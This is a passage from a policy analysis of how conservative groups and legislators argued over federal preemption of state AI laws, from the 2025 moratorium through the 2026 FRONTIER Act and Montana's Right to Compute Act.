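Other conservatives objected on principle. Utah state senator Heidi Balderree called federal interference "a constitutional issue" at a late-June press conference with seven other Republican state legislators, Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium* reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbied against the moratorium, hosted the event. Dan Knodl of Wisconsin asked Congress not to "put handcuffs on the laboratories that the states are".

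On 27 June, seventeen Republican governors (2025) asked congressional leaders to remove the provision. They supported the rest of the budget bill but called the removal of state authority without a proper public debate "the antithesis of what our Founders envisioned". The seventeen included Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Spencer Cox of Utah and Bill Lee of Tennessee, but not Abbott.

The reply starts from the Commerce Clause. Thierer (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, argued that the founders gave Congress power over interstate commerce so that it could remove barriers that states would otherwise put up. On this view, federalism never gave the states control of interstate markets. The Constitution was partly a response to commercial quarrels between states. A June article in the National Law Review quotes James Madison's complaint that New Jersey was working against New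 York's commercial plans, and Delaware against Pennsylvania's.

Thierer is right that states have no general claim to control national markets. But Madison's examples concern states that obstructed their neighbours' trade, whereas HB 149 treats Texan and Californian developers alike. Eric Lucero, a Republican legislator in Minnesota, also pointed out in the Associated Press's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) that many industries already deal with different state and local rules.

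In 1981 the Supreme Court struck down an Iowa law that banned 65-foot trucks from the state's roads. The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* uses the case to argue that a state may not treat part of a national network as its own, but accepts that Iowa may set speed limits. A truck can slow down when it enters Iowa, but its length is fixed for the whole trip. The same distinction applies to HB 149, which covers anyone whose product Texans use. If a company can change how its chatbot behaves just for users in Texas, the law resembles a speed limit. If it must retrain the model for everyone, the law is closer to the ban on long trucks. The moratorium would have blocked both kinds of law.

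A narrower constitutional objection, that Congress may not simply forbid states to legislate, has more force against the House text. It rests on *Murphy*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorise sports gambling but did not forbid the gambling itself, as the Yale Journal on Regulation explains. The House text likewise bound only the states. Supporters could answer that it barred only enforcement, and that the airline law of 1978 also forbids states to "enact or enforce" certain laws. A court might have ruled for either side. The Senate version was probably safer on this point, because a state could refuse the broadband money and keep its laws.

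### Congress had not acted

Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee senator whose amendment removed the moratorium, made a different argument. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, Blackburn (2025) wrote that Congress had failed to set national standards and that states were "standing in the gap". She wanted states to stay free to act until Congress passed "federally preemptive" laws such as her Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on digital imitations of people, and a privacy framework. Her objection to preemption would therefore end once Congress passed protections she approved of.

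Angela Paxton, the Republican who led the Texas senators' letter, also wanted limited federal rules on national security and interstate commerce, with states free to handle problems that affect their residents. The governors similarly complained that the moratorium would make everyone wait for "as-yet-unwritten regulations". They all cared more about timing than about any permanent division of power.

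Blackburn's complaint was that Congress had the power to govern the interstate AI market and had not used it. Thierer's constitutional argument shows that Congress has this power, which does not rebut her complaint and, if anything, makes the failure look worse. Thierer did urge Congress to act promptly, but he was still asking for a national framework in September, and the moratorium would have taken effect without one.

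Thierer had a better answer in existing law. His testimony cites the Massachusetts attorney general's statement that the state's consumer-protection, discrimination and data-security laws already apply to AI. In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, he added that states could still pass new technology-neutral rules. If he is right, the gap Blackburn described is smaller than it looks.

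How much protection states would lose under the moratorium depends on the harm. A state can forbid the unauthorised use of a singer's voice without mentioning AI, so Tennessee could probably rewrite its law that way. Laws against fraud and job discrimination don't need to mention AI either. A neutral version of Texas's ban on chatbots that pose as children in sexual conversations would be much harder to write, because the harm comes from the chatbot itself. Neutral laws are also a solution only if courts accept the supporters' reading of the moratorium's exceptions, under which generally applicable laws survive.

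Congress may pass no AI law because it has decided that existing laws are enough. Supporters of the moratorium could make this argument too, but they were promising national rules, so they could not easily claim that none were necessary.

### Technology companies, children and musicians

The third argument was that the moratorium would benefit large technology companies. On Steve Bannon's show, the conservative activist Mike Davis called it an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists", the Associated Press reported. Blackburn wrote that states were stopping large technology companies "from exploiting children, creators, and conservatives". Brandon Guffey, a Republican legislator in South Carolina, warned that children would die if states could not regulate AI, and cited a Florida teenager who killed himself after heavy use of an AI companion.

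The Heritage Foundation, the best-known conservative think tank in Washington, also opposed the moratorium. It is an SPN partner, not an affiliate, and Bridgett Wagner of Heritage sits on SPN's board. R Street, where Thierer works, is a partner too, so the network had national partners on both sides. Heritage's Daniel Cochrane told the Associated Press that all conservatives wanted to beat China: "I just think we have different prescriptions for doing so."

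An opinion article on Fox News in early June described how the moratorium could protect social media companies. The House text covered any automated system that issues a recommendation to influence a decision, which could include TikTok's main feed. At least 12 states required parental consent or age checks for minors on social media. Because those laws name social media platforms, they might not count as generally applicable, and the moratorium might void them.

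This argument is plausible for a law that restricts how a feed chooses videos for children. It is weaker for age checks, which control who may open an account and do not change the algorithm. Platforms could still have made the argument in court, and they have the money to litigate.

The article accepted that California and Colorado were writing bad laws, and proposed "narrow, targeted limits" on such bills. This is close to the Texas foundation's position, which also would not have left every state free to regulate AI as it liked.

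Supporters answered that creators should look to the federal government for protection. The Institute for Policy Innovation's *We Still Need a Moratorium on State AI Regulation* replied to Blackburn that copyright is a federal matter and AI is interstate commerce, so federal institutions will settle both. But copyright protects songs and recordings, not the sound of a singer's voice, which Tennessee's law protects. On child safety, supporters could point again to general laws and to the House exception for criminal penalties, which would have saved many bans on AI-generated child pornography. The governors ignored that exception when they wrote that states would lose the right to regulate AI "in any way", but they were writing about the Senate's bill, and its first version had removed the exception.

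Suspicion of large technology companies probably did more to defeat the moratorium than the constitutional argument did. Thierer told the Associated Press that the "animus surrounding Big Tech" among Republicans was "the differentiating factor". The positions of Blackburn and the Fox News article fit this explanation, since people concerned mainly with state sovereignty would not have been so ready to accept federal preemption on other terms.

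### The Institute for Family Studies poll

The Institute for Family Studies, another SPN partner and a think tank on marriage and children, surveyed voters about the moratorium. In *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, Toscano and Bailey (2025) reported that 55% opposed it, 18% supported it and 27% were unsure. YouGov ran the survey on 18 June with a nationally representative sample of 763 people who had voted in 2024. A simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, far too small to explain the gap between opposition and support.

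The Institute for Family Studies polled voters again in November, when Congress was reconsidering preemption. Its *Poll* asked whether they favoured using that year's military budget legislation to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence". This time 57% were opposed and 19% in favour.

The November question described a restriction on states and mentioned no federal rules to replace state laws. That was a fair description of the moratorium, so the two polls are decent evidence that most voters disliked blocking state laws and leaving nothing in their place. But a voter who wanted one strict national law would also have answered "oppose", as would someone who disliked attaching AI policy to a military bill. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether voters prefer state regulation to a federal standard. More than a quarter of the June sample had no opinion, and a question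 that mentioned conflicting state rules or competition with China might have persuaded some of them to take a side.

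## Narrower preemption: which state laws, and for how long

Congress can override some state AI laws and leave the rest in force. This targeted preemption requires Congress to choose which laws to displace, for how long, and whether to replace them with federal rules. The House version of the moratorium covered nearly all state laws aimed at AI and did not replace them with federal rules. It would have lasted ten years, which the failed Senate compromise cut to five.

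In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) called it unprecedented to displace so much state law and replace it with nothing. Even the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 left in place state laws on pilot licences, airport zoning and damaged luggage. Bullock wants preemption to be about as broad as the federal rules that come with it. If Congress protects whistleblowers at AI companies, it can displace state laws that do the same, but it has no reason to displace state laws on self-driving cars.

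Bullock's main evidence is the history of electricity. Power companies began supplying homes in the 1880s, when plants had to be within a few miles of their customers. Congress did not divide authority over electricity sales until 1935, after alternating current had made long-distance sales practical and courts had struck down state rules on those sales. Anyone trying to settle the question in 1890 would have been guessing. This is a good argument against a ten-year bar on nearly all state AI laws, but it is weaker as a plan for the present because it assumes that Congress will return to the subject every few years. Bullock concedes that polarisation makes this harder than it was.

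### The defence bill and the executive order

Republicans tried again in November 2025, when their House leaders considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military policy bill. Alvarez noted that President Trump backed the idea on social media a day after the first reports. Four days after the push began in earnest, there was still no public text, so legislators and think tanks were arguing over the measure without being able to check which state laws it would cover or for how long.

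Bullock expected the attempt to fail because, outside reconciliation, Republicans needed seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster, and Democrats were unlikely to give up state laws without federal rules in return. It did fail, and the defence bill became the second bill of 2025 to lose its preemption provision, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

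Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A president cannot displace state law by order alone, so the order relied on lawsuits and funding conditions. The attorney general was to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. If the Commerce Department judged a state's AI laws "onerous", the state would lose its claim to the part of its BEAD grant not used to build networks. The White House promised to spare laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

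The order achieved little in its first six months. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to complete most of the work, and only the Justice Department met the deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. By late June the Commerce Department had not published its list of onerous laws or the notice about broadband money. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was also late. On 1 July it asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's 2024 act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Colorado had already replaced that act in May. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, answered that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

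The Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado, but ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found no other sign in mid-June that the administration had sued a state over an AI law or withheld money. Legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year. The order may still have had some effect, since many of the new bills were narrower than those of 2024, and nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to write.

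### Eleven state think tanks ask for a pause

On 28 January 2026, seven weeks after the order, 43 organisations asked Congress for a law. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), the letter they signed, supports "a targeted federal approach that temporarily preempts certain state laws". Most of the signatories were national groups, among them the R Street Institute, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and several trade associations. Eleven were state think tanks:

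- the Bluegrass Institute (Kentucky)
- the Freedom Foundation of Minnesota
- the Goldwater Institute (Arizona)
- the James Madison Institute (Florida)
- the John Locke Foundation (North Carolina)
- the Mackinac Center for Public Policy (Michigan)
- the Mountain States Policy Center (Idaho)
- New Hampshire Pine Tree Public Policy
- the Pelican Institute for Public Policy (Louisiana)
- the Rhode Island Center for Freedom & Prosperity
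- the Rio Grande Foundation (New Mexico)

At least four of the eleven are SPN affiliates: the Freedom Foundation of Minnesota, the James Madison Institute, the Mountain States Policy Center and the Pelican Institute. People from all four had signed the earlier letter urging Texas to reject its first AI bill. In June 2025 much of the support from state think tanks had come from individual writers, but the eleven now signed as organisations, so preemption had gained institutional support in the states.

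The signatories were much less clear about what they supported. They named no state law they wanted Congress to block and did not say how many years the block should last. They limited the request to laws "specific to artificial intelligence" and said that existing laws, presumably general ones, would continue to apply. A three-year bar on rules for training AI models would fit that description. So would the moratorium, as its supporters read it, since it was temporary, aimed at AI-specific laws and came with exceptions. Only the word "targeted" seems to rule the moratorium out.

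The letter's vagueness probably helped attract signatures. The Goldwater Institute and the Mackinac Center could agree that some state laws go too far without agreeing on whether Colorado's was one of them. But the vagueness also means nobody can cite the letter as support for a particular bill. The signatories were somewhat clearer about what should replace the state laws. They wanted Congress to preempt first and write a "durable national framework" during the pause, a sequence that the moratorium's critics had distrusted.

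The Texas Public Policy Foundation, Heritage, the Independence Institute and the Virginia Institute did not sign the joint letter. This does not show that they opposed it, since a group can miss one for many reasons. The Virginia Institute and the Independence Institute's president had both backed the much broader moratorium. Heritage and the Texas foundation had objected to the moratorium, which might explain why they did not sign.

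### The White House framework

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Four days later, 32 signatories urged Congress to adopt it, in a letter published by Independent Women (2026), a conservative women's group. This request was clearer about which state laws would survive. The signatories endorsed a national standard for AI development and recognised a role for states in protecting children and consumers and preventing fraud.

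In January the signatories had promised that preemption would not lock in "a permanent regulatory outcome", but in March they asked for a national framework without mentioning an expiry date. This change is natural once there is a federal plan to adopt, but it matters to state think tanks because one that would accept preemption of its state's authority for a few years might not want to give up that authority permanently.

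Six of the eleven state groups signed again: the Bluegrass Institute, the Freedom Foundation of Minnesota, the Pelican Institute, the Rhode Island Center, the Rio Grande Foundation and the New Hampshire group. The Goldwater Institute, the James Madison Institute, the John Locke Foundation, the Mackinac Center and the Mountain States Policy Center did not. The Cicero Institute, a Texas-based state policy group, signed only in March.

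The loss of the time limit could explain why five groups dropped out, but so could the organisers' four-day deadline for collecting signatures. The March letter also praised Trump at length, which some nonpartisan charities may have preferred not to do. R Street was missing from the March letter too, although Adam Thierer had signed on its behalf in January.

The framework asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens" without settling which laws do. Almost every conservative in this debate opposes such burdens, but they disagree about whether a chatbot law in Utah or a hiring law in Colorado imposes one. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported that the plan conflicted with laws in both Republican and Democratic states.

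### From three years to no expiry date

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, the first detailed bipartisan proposal in Congress. For three years, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated how people use or deploy AI, and kept their generally applicable laws.

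According to Roll Call (2026), Trahan's office said the laws it had in mind included a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data and part of another on watermarking AI content. The safety laws for frontier models (the most powerful ones) in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", meaning that federal rules would govern their subject instead.

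The draft was narrower than the moratorium in every respect, but it still met strong resistance. On 16 June more than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that they were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter".

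Obernolte and Trahan then split off the part on frontier models and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: what developers disclose, who audits them, and which incidents they report. States would keep their general laws, rules for people who deploy or use AI, protections for minors, and control over their own purchases. The section has no expiry date, so this narrower preemption would be permanent.

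In return, the bill would create federal duties in the same three areas. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Every company that trains such a model would have to publish a report on the capabilities and risks of each new one. Those with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also need a published safety plan and a yearly independent audit. The largest would have to hire a licensed outside body to assess whether they were controlling the risks adequately. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, but state legislatures could not tighten the standards.

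This is close to the matching that Bullock recommended, except that a state could not order a safety audit of a company that trains a frontier model but spends less than $1 billion, even though the federal audit would not apply to that company.

The meaning of "new" could also be disputed. If it means obligations that states add after the bill becomes law, California's existing safety law would survive. The sponsors plainly intend otherwise, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as examples of what the clause targets. A court would have to decide how much weight to give the summary.

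### Which laws each proposal would block

The table applies three proposals to four state laws, assuming each proposal was in force at the same time as the law. The entries for the June draft are the least certain because it is hard to distinguish developing a product from deploying it.

| State law | House moratorium | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier safety law, SB 53 | Blocked | Blocked for three years | Disclosure and incident-reporting duties blocked, if "new" covers existing laws; whistleblower protections probably survive |
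| California's law on training-data summaries, AB 2013 | Blocked | Blocked for three years | Mostly survives, since it does not concern catastrophic risk |
| Texas's bans on harmful AI, in HB 149 | Mostly blocked | Bans on deploying such AI survive; bans on building it might not | Survive |
| Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions | Blocked | Duties on employers survive; duties on developers are open to dispute | Survives |

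The FRONTIER Act comes close to what the Texas Public Policy Foundation asked of Congress in May 2025, which was to block rules like California's and leave those of Texas in place. But the foundation disliked SB 1047 partly because it required precautions before anyone had done harm, and the FRONTIER Act would require safety plans and audits nationwide. Conservatives who object to such rules in California have little reason to prefer federal ones, which companies could not avoid by moving to Texas.

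The FRONTIER Act also would not address the supporters' original complaints. In 2025 their best example of a burdensome state law was Colorado's hiring rules, and the January signatories said that start-ups suffered most from the patchwork of state laws. The Act would leave Colorado's law in place, so a ten-person company with a hiring tool would gain nothing, while the largest AI developers would follow one federal safety law instead of several state ones. A version broad enough to help the small company would have to cover how businesses use AI, and would then also reach the child-safety, health and employment laws that Republican legislators have been passing.

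Some conservatives can support preemption if it comes with federal rules they like. Marsha Blackburn, who led the effort to remove the moratorium, released a bill in March 2026 that would override conflicting state laws, and called for "one federal rulebook for AI". Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the bill would also place a duty of care on developers, require safeguards for children who use chatbots, and end online platforms' legal protection from liability for what users post. A free-market group that signed the January letter could accept the bill's preemption but reject nearly all of its other provisions.

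Narrowing the moratorium reduces the disagreement but doesn't settle it. Hardly anyone in the free-market groups defends every state law, and few still want to block them all. They now have to say which laws are bad enough to block and what federal regulation they would accept in exchange. Their shared dislike of regulation helps them less with those questions. Blocking fewer laws changes little for people like Roy, who reject preemption altogether.

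Congress had still not passed a preemption statute by the end of November 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and on 19 November Trahan proposed rewriting the FRONTIER Act around "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones.

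A floor would be nearly the opposite of what the January signatories wanted. They complained that a few strict states could set the rules for the whole country. Trahan's revision would let those states keep their stricter rules and would override lighter rules elsewhere. It would also invite lawsuits over which law is more protective, since a state might require more audits but less disclosure than Congress does.

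### States that limit themselves

A state can also protect AI companies from its own regulators without Congress. Montana's Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, allows the government to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only when the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. American courts apply a similar test to many restrictions on speech, and laws often fail it. The act also requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to have a risk-management policy. The House moratorium would probably have blocked that requirement but left the act's limits on government in place.

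The Mountain States Policy Center has promoted the Montana law, and the American Legislative Exchange Council, which circulates model bills among conservative state legislators, adapted it for use in other states. A think tank that values both free enterprise and state authority can support this approach without the conflict that the moratorium created, because Montana can choose light regulation without stopping Colorado from choosing differently.

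Because the protection is an ordinary statute, a later legislature can repeal it or write an exception into a new law. Judges would also have to decide which interests are compelling. Preventing child sexual abuse surely is, but it is harder to say whether explaining a rejected job application would count.

Montana also cannot override other states' rules. A developer in Billings that sells software to employers in Denver must still follow Colorado's law. The Mountain States Policy Center seems to have recognised this limit, since it also signed the January letter asking Congress to intervene.
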